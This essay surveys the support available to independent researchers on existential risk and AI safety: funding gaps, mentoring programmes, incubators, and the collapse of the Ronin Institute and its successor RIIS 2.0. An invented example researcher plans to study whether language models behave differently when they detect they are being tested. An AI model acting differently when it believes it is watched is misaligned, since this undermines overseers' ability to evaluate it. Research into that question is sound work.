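# Research institutes for independent researchers on existential risk

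## Independent researchers and the support they lack

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The most often cited examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, including alignment, which tries to make them pursue the goals their developers intend. Many of the people who study these subjects work for universities, think tanks, government institutes or AI companies. Others work from home or at a rented desk, supported by a grant or savings, or in the evenings after another job. A range of organisations now provides them with some of what an employer would. It is hard to establish how much this helps, because most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves or from people they have helped, and much of the rest is about scholars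 in all fields.

An independent researcher, here, is someone who does research that no university, laboratory or research organisation employs them to do, whether or not they have a grant. The EA Forum's *Independent research* entry has nearly the same definition. (The Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.) On the entry's discussion page, the man who wrote the definition was confident that a bank clerk who does AI safety research in his free time counts as independent. He was much less confident that he himself did, since he worked for two research organisations and also did research that belonged to neither job. Funders can be stricter. Applicants to the ISRF's *Independent Scholar Fellowship (ISF11)*, a European scheme for social research, must not hold any appointment, even part-time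 or temporary, at an institution of higher education and research. A chemistry lecturer who writes about AI risk at weekends would not meet this rule, although the Forum's definition counts them as independent.

A support organisation is any body that supplies independent researchers with services an employer would normally provide.

### What an employer supplies

A research job normally comes with a salary and benefits, a legal body that can accept grants, and an affiliation to list on papers. It also provides library subscriptions, equipment, a supervisor, colleagues, a committee that reviews the ethics of studies on people, and someone who can later write a reference. Employers provide these unevenly, so the fair comparison for independent research is with an ordinary research job rather than an ideal one. Gavin Taylor (gavintaylor on the EA Forum), a biologist who left university research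 to work independently on pandemic countermeasures, recalls getting no structured help with editing or graphics as an academic, and he also had a low opinion of academic management.

An invented case illustrates the effects of each gap. Hanna, a machine-learning engineer in Kraków, leaves her job with a one-year grant of $60,000 from a small fund. She wants to find out whether language models behave better when they can detect that they are being tested, and whether people who read the transcripts notice the difference.

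Hanna receives the money in one payment. Nobody deducts tax, pays into a pension or insures her against illness, and she does not know whether she owes income tax. Taylor had the same doubt when he received a grant in Brazil from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on existential risk. Staff who handled the grant told him that many recipients paid tax, and his accountant thought he would have to. A tax lawyer read the grant agreement and concluded that he owed none, because Brazil exempts research grants that give the donor no advantage. Hanna knows no such lawyer, so she sets aside a third of the money to be safe and lives on the rest.

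In March a foundation offers Hanna another $20,000 for computing, but its rules allow payments only to registered charities. This is a common obstacle. In *Broadening the Knowledge Economy through Independent Scholarship* (Federation of American Scientists, 2022), Arika Virapongse notes that US federal agencies and many American foundations support only people affiliated with a legally recognised institution, such as a nonprofit. Hanna has no such affiliation, so the offer lapses and she runs smaller experiments than she had planned. Old equipment is a smaller problem of the same kind. Taylor once found that the battery in his 2012 laptop had swollen, and he replaced it with the original battery, which had died long before.

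She loses a few afternoons to paywalls. Machine-learning papers are mostly free to read, but the psychology papers on how people detect lies often are not. Taylor recommends Unpaywall, a browser extension that finds legal free copies, and this is probably the problem of hers that is closest to being solved.

The journal she has in mind will want proof of ethics approval for the half of her study that involves human readers. At a university she would send the plan to an ethics committee, but she has no committee to ask. She could pay a commercial board to review it, but she doesn't know such boards exist, so she drops that half of the project.

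An independent researcher may get the same ambiguous result from her main experiment three times by June, when a supervisor might have told her in April to change the design. Taylor describes this lack of oversight as a major thing holding him back. He wanted a detached person to think about which approach to take to an open-ended problem and when to change direction, not someone to check that he was working. He also found it hard to put his independent research first. He kept returning to old academic collaborations, partly because dropping a half-finished project felt like breaking a norm and partly because they came with a team.

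Colleagues can tell a researcher in passing what everyone else is currently worried about, which a supervisor cannot do. In a Long-Term Future Fund grant assessment quoted on the EA Forum discussion page, Daniel Eth said he thought the largest danger for long-term independent researchers was that their work drifts away from the real concerns of the field. He added that they get little feedback on their projects or skills, and that good work can go unread because no organisation circulates it. He suggested sharing unfinished work more widely. Isolation is also unpleasant. One former participant in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers, said in its 2024 alumni survey that independent research is "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

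Hanna submits her paper in October and types "Independent" in the box for her institution. This puts her at little disadvantage where reviewers do not see authors' names. A company she writes to for data never replies, and she cannot tell whether her lack of an institution is the reason.

In December she applies for a job and a second grant. Both applications need a reference from someone who has watched her work, and nobody has. In a third-quarter 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 21 respondents credited the programme with getting them a reference from a mentor, and 30 with a stronger CV (MATS, 2026). These are the opinions of alumni who chose to answer, but they suggest that people who have had a referee value one.

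These losses are very unequal, and the visible ones may not be the worst. Hanna knows the same day that she has lost $20,000, but she may never find out that she lost two months to a bad design.

### The proposal of 2022

In early 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held a public competition for project ideas. One entry, *Infrastructure to support independent researchers*, also appears among Taylor's own posts, which confirms that he wrote it. He was then on the board of IGDORE, a virtual institute whose member scholars can name it as their affiliation.

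Taylor writes that effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) appear to have relatively more independent researchers than academia does. He says that independence frees people from academic bureaucracy and bad incentives, but that it also brings difficulties. These range from routine ones, such as getting access to paywalled publications, to more restrictive ones, such as a lack of mentorship and limited opportunities for professional development. Virtual institutes had recently begun to offer academics working alone an affiliation for journal submissions and help with managing grants, and Taylor wanted one designed for this community. He planned first to find out what independent researchers in these areas mainly need, then to support the creation of an institute that addresses those needs. He expected more and better independent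 research to make the community more diverse, both demographically and geographically.

Taylor gives no figure for the opening claim, which he hedges with "appear". Figures for either side of the comparison would have been hard to find. Virapongse, whose proposals he names as an inspiration, complains that there is little concrete data on who does independent scholarship in any field, or how and why they do it. She wanted the US National Science Foundation to pay for research to find out.

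The proposed remedy also doesn't fit the difficulties well. Taylor says virtual institutes provide affiliation and grant management. He doesn't list mentorship, whose absence he considers one of the more restrictive difficulties, or the oversight he found lacking in his own work. The Federation of American Scientists paper adds that such institutes generally cannot give their members ethics review boards, software licences, laboratory space, scientific equipment, computing services or libraries. Virapongse thought agreements with universities and federal laboratories could fill some of these gaps, for instance by letting a university's ethics board review outsiders' studies. The gaps don't rule out the proposal, but they are a good reason to do the survey first, because an institute built on the existing pattern might solve the problems that hurt researchers least.

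Both writers also had a stake in the answer. Taylor helped to govern one virtual institute, and the Institute for Progress' *Arika Virapongse* page lists her as community director of another, the Ronin Institute. They knew the work firsthand, but they were also likely to see an institute as the natural solution. Taylor's other stated inspiration was a set of recent posts by Linch Zhang. These were probably the two questions that the EA Forum lists under 17 February 2022, in which Zhang asked independent researchers how they stayed productive and what their biggest bottlenecks were. The replies are a start on a survey of researchers' needs, but they come only from forum readers who chose to answer.

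No published survey or institute can be traced to the proposal. The Future Fund collapsed with FTX in November of the same year, and it is unknown whether it would otherwise have paid for the project.

### How many there are

There is no known count of independent AI safety researchers for 2025 or 2026. One is unlikely to exist, because people usually measure the field by listing organisations and adding up their staff.

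*AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the most recent attempt and shows the difficulty. In spring 2026, a contractor spent several weeks trying to find every AI safety organisation for MATS and to determine or estimate each one's headcount and spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later that year. Some people turned up several times, including a funder listed at four organisations. The search missed others entirely, including the contractor, who was doing paid work on AI safety at the time. It would miss a researcher like Hanna for the same reason.

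The closest available figure is older and covers a small group. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who answered, 29% (about 21 people) said they were doing alignment research independently, and 49% said they were working or interning on alignment or on control (methods for keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Respondents made up 46% of the roughly 157 alumni, so even if none of the others worked independently, the share would be about 13%.

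This is decent evidence that independent work was common among people who had recently finished one training programme. The figure is a poor guide to the field as a whole, because new graduates may be between jobs and the sample did not include established staff at laboratories and universities. The later MATS survey had 123 respondents in 2025, but it cannot be used to update the figure. The published analysis groups respondents by type of employer, such as AI safety organisations, frontier laboratories, government and academia, and gives no share for people working alone.

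The pool of people who might work independently is large. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort, and the programme made about 120 offers. Some of the rest presumably carry on alone, but nobody has published how many. A proper count could perhaps start with funders' records of grants to individuals rather than a list of organisations, but it would still miss people who support their research with an unrelated job.

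### Which organisations meet which needs

Several kinds of organisation have formed to meet these needs, and a researcher may have to combine them. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charity of its own. Some institutes go further and employ salaried affiliates, who choose their own research agenda within the institute's field. Taylor points out that virtual institutes can both administer grants and act as formal employers, which matters to people whose healthcare or welfare benefits depend on having an employer. The Ronin Institute is now a Californian nonprofit, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), the part of US tax law that covers charities.

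The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) manages research expenses for 26 research groups and also pays living stipends to some researchers, according to the *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. Researchers can also find company in shared offices. One MATS alumnus said that joining LISA, a London office for AI safety researchers, had given them friends in several organisations who pass on information.

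| Need | Kind of organisation that can meet it |
|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | Institute with salaried affiliates; a virtual institute that acts as formal employer |
| Legal body for grants | Fiscal sponsor; virtual institute with charitable status |
| Affiliation | Virtual institute |
| Journal access | Library that shares its resources by agreement; free tools such as Unpaywall |
| Supervision | Mentoring programme such as MATS |
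| Colleagues | Shared office such as LISA; the online community of a virtual institute |
| Equipment and computing | Funder that pays for it directly; charity that manages research expenses, such as BERI |
| Ethics review | University whose board reviews outside studies by agreement |
| References | Mentoring programme |

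## Arguments for and against supporting independent work

Independent researchers lack much that employees have, but that doesn't mean anyone should pay to supply it. A donor with $60,000 could fund Hanna, the engineer in Kraków, for a year, or give the money to an organisation that would hire somebody, perhaps Hanna. People often confuse two questions. One is whether independent work deserves funding, given what else the money could do. The other is whether a dedicated institute helps independent researchers more than a grant or a job would. A donor can consistently think that Hanna should get her grant and that an institute for people like her would be a waste.

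### Freedom from an employer's interests

The simplest argument in favour is that independent research is less distorted because it is free from employers' interests. Taylor made this argument about academia in his 2022 proposal. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, describes this freedom in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He spends about a day on each grant application, typically hears back within a month or so, and publishes most of his work on the forum LessWrong. In academia, he found it common for researchers to invent reasons why their work would help the world, and his undergraduate teachers explicitly taught him to do this.

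A funder makes the matching argument about AI companies in *The case for independent AI safety funding*. Investors give these companies reason to speed up development and to prefer safety measures that also improve their finances. This is a good reason to pay for research outside the companies, but not specifically for people who work alone. The funder concludes that somebody should support researchers at nonprofits and in academia, and a salaried researcher at a charity is as free of an AI company's investors as Hanna is.

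Hanna still has to please whoever pays her. If many independent researchers depend on the same few fund managers, the managers' tastes could narrow research much as an employer's would. Wentworth thought the Long-Term Future Fund suited his kind of work better than any other funder. He guessed that its managers cared more about a plausible path to usefulness than about which side an applicant took in the field's disputes. He had received several of its grants, so he knew the process well and had reason to view it favorably.

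### Agendas that no employer would fund

Wentworth's main argument is about the kind of research that alignment is. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment researchers don't yet have the right frames for thinking about their problems.
2. Finding those frames takes people who form their own view of what the key problems are.
3. People who work within an existing organisation's agenda are tied to its frames, and independent researchers are not.
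4. So the field has a particular need for independent researchers.

Wentworth calls such a field preparadigmatic, meaning its members share no settled methods or starting points. He quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations. He concedes that someone with an unfamiliar agenda has to write at length about why the problem matters and why the chosen tools might work, both to get paid and to get useful replies. Experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, though he thinks they are much more likely to comment if someone asks them directly.

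Researchers looking for new frames may also end up repeating old ones. Wentworth cites a remark by Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, that most people who try an untried direction end up in the obvious one that everybody else has tried. To avoid this, Wentworth recommends using knowledge the rest of the field lacks. He himself drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory, and he wrote mainly for people with roughly graduate-level technical training. His argument therefore applies to a fairly small group.

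People disagree about whether the field needs more frames. In 2023 Catalyze Impact, a new organisation, proposed an incubator for independent AI safety researchers, partly because they would pursue a wider range of research "bets". One commenter doubted that more bets would help if each was an idiosyncratic theory, and pointed out that independent researchers could work within established frameworks instead. Another argued that small, loosely connected groups explore more widely, because most people are reluctant to adopt ideas their peers haven't approved, and that if some groups go badly wrong, the damage is mostly limited to those groups. The second commenter relied on an analogy with how species spread, and neither offered evidence from alignment research. If the field has enough frames, Wentworth's argument gives no special reason to fund people outside organisations, because employees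 can work within established frameworks too.

### Hobbhahn's perceived paradox

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Some advice on independent research*, raised the best-known difficulty. He was sympathetic: he had done independent research beside his PhD for about a year and was about to spend six months on AI safety full-time. An independent researcher, he wrote, has to set an agenda, stay disciplined, and evaluate and correct their own work, besides having basic research skills. People usually learn these things from mentors, in a PhD or in a company's research team. This creates what he called a perceived paradox:

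1. Existing institutions often want to hire people who have these skills.
2. People who lack them are unlikely to do good research alone.
3. So there seem to be few situations in which independent research makes sense.

Hobbhahn himself rejected the conclusion. An institution may want someone but have no suitable job for them. It may have no vacancy, or it may not be interested in the person's agenda, which was how Hobbhahn saw Wentworth's case. The person may want to work only a few hours a week because of their family. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, commented that he had worked independently because he didn't want to move cities and few organisations that might hire him took remote staff. Students with research training from another subject also have the skills to do useful side projects.

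The difficulty is more serious for newcomers. Hobbhahn guessed at the usual course of an independent project. A plausible proposal wins a grant, the researcher meets unexpected obstacles and shrinks the project twice, and the money runs out with a small part of the project unfinished. The researcher publishes what there is, gets some polite encouragement and moves on, dissatisfied. Hobbhahn gave no figures on how often this happens. A commenter, Jozdien, described a similar disappointment after trying to do original work before he knew enough to tell what was original. Hobbhahn suggested that many such people should aim to learn first, for instance by replicating existing results. A funder can reasonably pay for that, but it should then judge the grant by what the person learned.

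Grantmakers have had similar doubts. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant report, Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, wrote that he tended to apply "a fairly high bar to long-term independent research" because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. He was explaining a $60,000 grant to Shimi for a year of independent alignment research. Gleave was reassured that Shimi had a PhD, and so could probably make progress with little oversight, and that Evan Hubinger, an established alignment researcher, was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. It also reassured Gleave that Shimi eventually wanted a job at an organisation but was finding it hard to get one during the pandemic.

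Gleave was evidently willing to fund independent work when something made up for the isolation. In the same round, the fund gave Wentworth $35,000, and four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score. Gleave's remark is five years old and describes one manager's practice, so it is poor evidence of what funders think today. It does suggest that an hour a week with the right person can address much of the concern about isolation, at least for someone already trained, though finding enough people like Hubinger is a harder problem.

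### More applicants than places

Another argument for support is that many capable people want to work on AI safety, but organisations can't hire or supervise most of them. Without help, they will take less useful jobs or even jobs making AI more powerful, so someone should help them work independently. *Training People to Work Independently on AI Safety*, a short 2022 proposal, made this argument and counted fewer than ten organisations where someone could do AI safety full-time. Catalyze made the same argument a year later, when it estimated that between 100 and 300 people were doing AI safety research.

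Theomachia Labs, a later project, took the argument furthest. Its founders claimed that AI safety fellowships together accept fewer than 5% of applicants, and they proposed a decentralised laboratory where hundreds or eventually thousands of volunteers could start work without waiting for a place. The laboratory would be very selective about research topics but relatively unselective about people. Expert advisers would choose the direction, and prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, would provide a further check, though the founders had not yet worked out how. They reported more than 20 applications in a week from private announcements alone. No later account of its research has surfaced, so it is unclear whether the volunteers produced anything.

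The available recent figures are consistent with fierce competition. MATS made offers to about 5% of its summer 2026 applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for 14 fellowships, 35% more applications than the year before (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). But low acceptance rates can exaggerate the surplus of applicants, because people apply to several programmes. For example, if 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes and each admits a different 50, every programme accepts 5% of its applicants, but 25% of the people get a place.

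Rejection rates also don't measure how many of the rejected applicants could do good research. Theomachia answered that good management could make more people useful, and that the field was short of management and institutions. That may be right, but it is a strange argument for independence. Volunteers who follow a shared agenda, chosen by experts and coordinated by staff, have something closer to an unpaid job, without the freedom that Wentworth valued most.

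Adding people also has drawbacks. In the May 2021 report, Gleave wrote that he would rather have ten researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than eleven who each produce one, although the total is the same. A larger group needs more communication, and he thought a field's reputation, which affects who joins, depended partly on the average reputation of its researchers.

Geography is a better reason to think that some capable people are missing out. Many of the places are in Berkeley and London. Over 200 people a week use Constellation's shared workspace in Berkeley, according to its job advertisement *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*. LASR Labs, which puts people in supervised teams of three or four to write a paper, requires 13 weeks full-time in London. People who can't move may be just as capable, and a grant would let them work where they live. But so would a remote job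 or a nearby employer. Talos Network considers Europe's AI governance field thin and has chosen to build an incubator for new policy organisations there.

Independent work also excludes some people. Catalyze came to think it was a bad option for anyone with a mortgage and a family, a group that probably includes many of the experienced people the field would like to attract.

### A grant, an institute or a job

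Catalyze's 2023 proposal was the clearest attempt to provide more than a grant. The incubator would help promising people raise money, match them with mentors and peers, coach them and hold them to their plans, and act as their fiscal sponsor. As sponsor, it would formally employ researchers who already had funding, which would relieve them of administration and give them an affiliation. Catalyze's founder, Alexandra Bos, told a commenter that this should not constrain their research.

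Another commenter thought most of this already existed, and named MATS and the volunteer-based AI Safety Camp among several overlapping programmes. Bos agreed that the services weren't new, but thought most of the added value lay in combining them for people who had already finished a training programme. Her answer is reasonable if researchers lose a lot of time assembling help from different places, but nobody had measured this.

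The incubator for independent researchers never got a proper test. Bos planned a pilot for July 2023. A later comment on Catalyze Impact's *Co-found an incubator for independent AI Safety researchers*, written after the project had won funding from Lightspeed, a grant programme, gave the last quarter of the year as the new date. But later in 2023 Catalyze was instead raising money for its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator*, a plan to bring up to 20 researchers and entrepreneurs together for three months to found research organisations. Catalyze now saw independent research as something talented people resorted to because jobs were scarce, and it wanted to create more employers.

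The full budget was $635,000, enough for about ten grants of the size Shimi received. Catalyze raised roughly $130,000 by mid-2024 and ran an adjusted version of the programme from November 2024 to February 2025, which produced eleven organisations. Participants estimated that it had sped up their progress as founders by about 11 months on average, but nobody else has checked this estimate. Catalyze's network of seed funders had given a total of about $315,000 to three organisations that Catalyze considered promising. By autumn 2025, Catalyze's whole stated mission was to incubate organisations (Catalyze Impact, *Catalyze is hiring*).

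Catalyze's change of plan is some evidence against an institute for independent researchers, since the people best placed to build one decided that something else was more useful. The evidence is weak because Catalyze changed course before reporting any results for individuals, and its later results concern founders, who have different needs.

The money spent on an institute could instead fund more researchers. For example, if 20 researchers each have a grant of $60,000 and an institute could serve them all for $300,000 a year, the same $300,000 would pay for five more researchers. If those five were as good as the others, the institute would have to raise the value of each member's work by a quarter to break even. It would need to do less if the next five applicants were weaker, or if Gleave is right that a smaller and more productive group is better. Cheap services such as an affiliation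 could easily break even, but they may change the research very little. Mentoring might change it more, but it takes time from people who could be supervising employees.

The calculation doesn't settle whether the 20 should have received grants. Supporters of independent work would have to show that it produces research which wouldn't otherwise exist and which is worth more than what an organisation would have done with the money. A list of successful independents isn't enough, because some of them might have done as well in a job. Sceptics would have to show that the people they turn away find better positions, or that organisations can use extra money to create well-supervised posts, because the advantages of a job over working alone don't help someone who can't get one.

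### Posts and AI tools in 2026

The supply of jobs has changed since Wentworth and Hobbhahn wrote. Resolution, a large new organisation that wants to use theory to find principled reasons for confidence that an AI system is aligned, has a base in Berkeley and researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A theorist who refuses to move now has at least one more possible employer. This weakens both Wentworth's case and Byrnes's reason for working alone, but doesn't remove either, since Resolution has its own agenda and theorists with a different one would still have to look elsewhere. Training has also grown. MATS has supported 446 researchers, according to its co-director Ryan Kidd, and each new cohort adds people who may want the same jobs. There is no count of vacancies to compare with the number of applicants.

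AI research tools make some parts of working alone easier. Hanna can have an AI agent write her code and criticise her drafts, which used to take colleagues or a lot of time. If agents take over more of the routine work, she will spend more of her effort choosing questions and judging the answers. Hobbhahn thought people usually learn these skills, among others, from mentors. The tools might teach her some of them too, but there is little evidence yet on whether they do.

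They could also widen the gap between insiders and outsiders. Nguyen notes in *Chi Nguyen's Shortform* that a laboratory may keep its best models from the public because they are dangerous, and wants laboratories to transfer those models' safety research abilities to public models. According to a description published by Catalyze Impact, one company from its pilot plans to automate safety research but will share some of its infrastructure only with vetted researchers and organisations. A larger grant won't get Hanna access on those terms, but an employer might, as might an institute that could vouch for its members. In 2023, a commenter suggested that Catalyze's incubator arrange access to AI companies' models for its researchers.

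## Virtual institutes that offer an affiliation

Virtual institutes have members but no premises, and they offer affiliations and grant management to scholars in every field. Probably few of their members study existential risk, but Taylor used these institutes as the model for the one he proposed in *Infrastructure to support independent researchers*.

Entries to the FTX Future Fund's competition closed on 7 March 2022, according to *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition* (2022). The prize was $5,000 for an idea good enough to join the fund's public list, so even a winner would have needed far more money to start an institute. The model looked healthy when he wrote. The Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship, a charity in New Jersey, had just had its highest annual income, over $1.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Ronin Institute For Independent Scholarship Incorporated*,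 a summary of its tax filings. By early 2025 it had closed. A new body with almost the same name offers an affiliation but doesn't manage grants.

### Joining the new Ronin Institute

Hanna, the engineer in Kraków who typed "Independent" on her paper, could apply to the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0). She would first have to attend one of its events, most of which are online, and meet some of its members, called Fellows. She would need to be at least 18, have academic achievement equivalent to a year at an accredited university, and intend in good faith to pursue scholarship, though there is no minimum number of hours. The institute refuses anyone whom it or a similar body has rejected or removed for proven misconduct. Applicants must mark any parts of the form they used an AI tool to complete, but they needn't mention help with grammar.

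At least two members of a volunteer working group would read Hanna's application. The group would then make a recommendation to the Council, the institute's board, and she could expect an answer within about 60 days. If the Council accepted her, she would pay $100 for twelve months. Scholars from low- and middle-income countries can ask for a discount, but Hanna would not qualify because Poland is a high-income country.

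In return, Hanna could put the institute's name on her papers, proposals and talks. She would get an email address on its domain, an entry in its public directory, and access to its events and Discord chat server. RIIS 2.0 has its own identifier in the Research Organization Registry, which helps databases match papers with the right institution. It has no departments, and all Fellows have the same rank. They may hold other affiliations, including a university post.

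Fellows also run the institute, which has no paid administrative staff. Under its bylaws, the Council has three to fifteen members, all Fellows, and volunteer working groups handle applications, technology and finance. An interim Council has governed since the institute began. Fellows have elected six people to replace it, who take office on 27 October 2026. A vote of the Fellows counts only if at least 15 Fellows or 10% of them, whichever is greater, take part.

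Membership therefore costs little but may take a lot of time. RIIS 2.0 tells prospective Fellows that it will rely on them to create the further benefits it hopes to offer. A working group might give Hanna some of the company she lacks, but few of its members will know machine learning, and helping with other people's application forms would take evenings away from her experiment.

### What the affiliation leaves out

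A foundation offered Hanna $20,000 but could pay it only to a registered charity, and she had no charity to receive it. RIIS 2.0 is a charity, but it couldn't have helped because it doesn't currently administer grants or act as a fiscal sponsor. It is still building the financial, legal and compliance systems for that work. The bylaws allow Fellows to request such arrangements, and the institute may agree to them in future, but it doesn't offer them as a routine service. Besides charitable status, handling a grant requires somebody to run a payroll and keep accounts that will satisfy the funder.

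Hanna would also still lack ethics approval for the half of her study that involves human readers. RIIS 2.0 has no ethics board, so Fellows must find out for themselves whether they need a review and arrange any they need. It can't afford journal subscriptions for them. It has no laboratory either, but says Fellows who need one often have a second affiliation, work with someone who has access, or rent space for a short time.

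RIIS 2.0 also states explicitly that an affiliation doesn't mean the institute funded, supervised, reviewed or approved the research. The two people who read Hanna's application would assess her, but nobody at the institute would check her paper.

Universities don't normally check their employees' papers before publication either, but a university pays the author a salary and has usually chosen them over other candidates. It can also require them to go through its ethics board, and it has procedures for investigating misconduct. A reader who sees RIIS 2.0 beside Hanna's name learns that she belongs to a community of scholars and has agreed to its rules, but almost nothing about whether her experiment is sound.

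How much an institute's name conveys about an author depends partly on how many applicants the institute rejects. In November 2025, an organiser of the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship (General Partnership), a separate group that also uses the Ronin name, claimed that everyone who had applied to RIIS 2.0 had been accepted. In the same message, *updates, site etc* (2025), the organiser questioned whether the criteria were loose in order to raise revenue. The organiser was a critic of RIIS 2.0 and gave no figures. Even if the claim is right, it is weak evidence of carelessness, because applicants attend an event and read the requirements first, so most of them may qualify. RIIS 2.0 also aims to support scholars whom the tenure track leaves out, including part-time scholars, and a strict test of publications would exclude many of them. But a funder of AI safety research couldn't use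 such an affiliation to pick out good applicants.

The affiliation could still help Hanna in small ways, and at $100 a year it would be worth buying even if it helped only occasionally. She could use it on forms that require an institution, and the company that ignored her request for data might have answered an email from an institute's address. Whether it would help her post papers on arXiv, the main preprint server in her field, depends on arXiv's rules.

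### How the old institute grew and closed

The first Ronin Institute incorporated in New Jersey in 2012 and reported an income of $16,147 for the year to September 2013. Eight years later its income was $1,256,172, nearly all of it from contributions, a category that includes government grants. According to ProPublica, about 60% of its spending that year went on wages for people other than its executives.

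Its administration didn't keep up. Under the rules of the time, a US organisation that spent $750,000 or more of federal grant money in a year had to have an audit. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 322455* (2024) reproduces findings from the institute's audit for the year to September 2022, when it spent $879,501 under six federal programmes, about three-quarters of it under a computer science programme. The auditor tested six payroll payments and found none adequately documented. The institute also had no written rules for purchasing, which the auditor attributed to its having had no external audit before 2021. The audit report was due by the end of June 2023 but was not ready until long afterwards, following turnover among the accounting staff. All three findings repeated earlier ones, and management did not comment on any of them.

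Administering grants also brought in little money for such demanding work. The institute generally charged federal grants 10% for overheads, though some awards allowed a different rate. At 10% on every award, the $879,501 would have included about $80,000 to cover all its accounting, payroll, insurance and legal costs. RIIS 2.0 would need dues from 800 Fellows to raise as much, which is a good reason to be slow to take on grants.

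ProPublica lists five board members for the year to September 2024, three of whom left between January and April 2024. That April, the board announced that the institute would close. One former member recalls that the board's final letter described the directors as tired and overwhelmed and mentioned no financial trouble, but this is a second-hand account from someone who distrusted the directors.

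Some members tried to stop the closure. *Establish Facts* (2024), a shared draft dated 3 May, called for volunteers to replace the board and contained templates for complaints to the authorities and the institute's funders. Its contributors considered the closure unlawful. About ten members also gave $100 each towards a lawyer. According to one organiser, the lawyer concluded that they could do little to prevent the board from dissolving the institute.

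According to Saydjari (2025), in *Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0) By-laws Group Progress Update*, the board filed for dissolution on 20 September 2024 and New Jersey granted it four days later. The institute finished winding up its funds in February 2025, which is why its final tax return gives a later date for the closure. Members had already moved many of their conversations to Discord. In March 2025, Tse (2025), in *Ronin Communications*, told them that someone had deactivated their Slack workspace, where most discussion used to happen. He had also found that messages to the institute's email addresses now bounced. Members had previously been able to receive email at those addresses but not send it.

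Former members began drafting bylaws for a replacement in June 2024 and incorporated RIIS 2.0 in California on 23 April 2025. The next day, the state certified a filing that lists it as a nonprofit public benefit corporation (California Secretary of State's *Statement of Information* (2025)). The founders had no outside funding. Some lent the money for filing fees and insurance without interest, and one hosted meetings on a video account left over from a university job.

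In replies to Saydjari, several former members complained that the interim Council had appointed itself and that the bylaws were bureaucratic. One thought a year of higher education was a very low bar for a research scholar. The lawyer had also advised against California, and a survey of members had favored Colorado by 39% to 33%. RIIS 2.0 explains that Colorado requires a physical address, which a virtual institute doesn't have, and that the group had legal contacts in California. Defenders of the process pointed out that meetings had been open and that members could now amend the bylaws, which they said had not been possible at the old institute.

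RIIS 2.0 says it is legally separate from its predecessor and cannot deal with former members' claims against the old institute. Those members had to apply and pay like anyone else. Before RIIS 2.0 opened, Allan Tameshtit, one of the volunteers, asked who would join if dues were no more than about $100. About 23 people said yes, one said no and two said maybe, though the mailing list alone had about 150 subscribers.

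### Complaints about missing money

Some former members allege that money disappeared before the old institute closed. In *RI grant funding, summary financials and closing accounts* (2025), a thread on the former members' mailing list, one of them wrote that over $3.5 million in grants had passed through the institute in its final two years and that it had also held more than $300,000 for running costs. In her view, nobody had accounted for the money. In an earlier thread on the same list, one member mentioned a possible loss of $250,000, and another suggested it was more than $1 million. These figures differ so much that the members probably had no agreed set of accounts.

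The institute's tax filings give smaller sums for those last years. The table combines figures from ProPublica and Siviq's *Ronin Institute for Independent*, another collection of charity data.

| Period | Income | Spending | Assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2021 | $1,256,172 | $1,059,268 | $333,448 |
| Year to September 2022 | $886,094 (contributions only) | Not available | Not available |
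| Year to September 2023 | $783,575 | $829,423 | $165,301 |
| Year to September 2024 | $299,965 | $298,304 | $102,669 |
| October 2024 to 14 February 2025 | $4,847 | $107,516 | $0 |

The institute received about $3.13 million in contributions over the whole period, but only $1.08 million of that came in the last two full years. It once had more than $300,000, but that was in September 2021. In most of these years it spent roughly what it received, largely on wages, so its total grants are a poor guide to how much it should have had left.

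This doesn't prove that the accounts were right. In a note to the final tax return, which Siviq reproduces, the last directors warned that the return might be incomplete. They had taken office in October 2023 but did not get access to the bank account until February 2024, and they wrote that outgoing board members and bookkeepers had not given them all the financial records. They answered "no" to the form's question about diversion or misuse of assets without having the full records.

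The last few months are the hardest to interpret. In October 2024 the institute had $102,669, of which $68,606 was restricted to purposes the donors had named. By February it had spent $67,035 on wages and payroll taxes and about $13,000 on accounting, and had returned $15,011 to the US National Science Foundation. The published figures don't show what happened to the rest of the restricted money. Paying staff can be a proper use of a grant, so the spending on wages isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but it doesn't resolve the complaints.

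In the 2022 audit, the closest thing to an official finding, the auditor found that the institute's records were poor and could not determine how much of the payroll spending, if any, to question. The auditor did not find that anyone had taken money, and no official finding of theft or misappropriation has come to light. In the year to September 2024 the institute spent too little to need another federal audit, and its final return reports no audited accounts, so there may never have been an outside check on the closure. Former members discussed asking the US tax authority to investigate, and one circulated the complaint form.

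### IGDORE and the Seeds of Science Research Collective

IGDORE, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education, is the virtual institute that Taylor helped govern when he made his proposal. It describes itself as an independent research institute that aims to improve science, science education, and the quality of life of researchers and their families. It strongly supports open research, in which scholars share data and materials where possible so that others can verify and repeat the work, and it expects affiliates to follow a code of research conduct.

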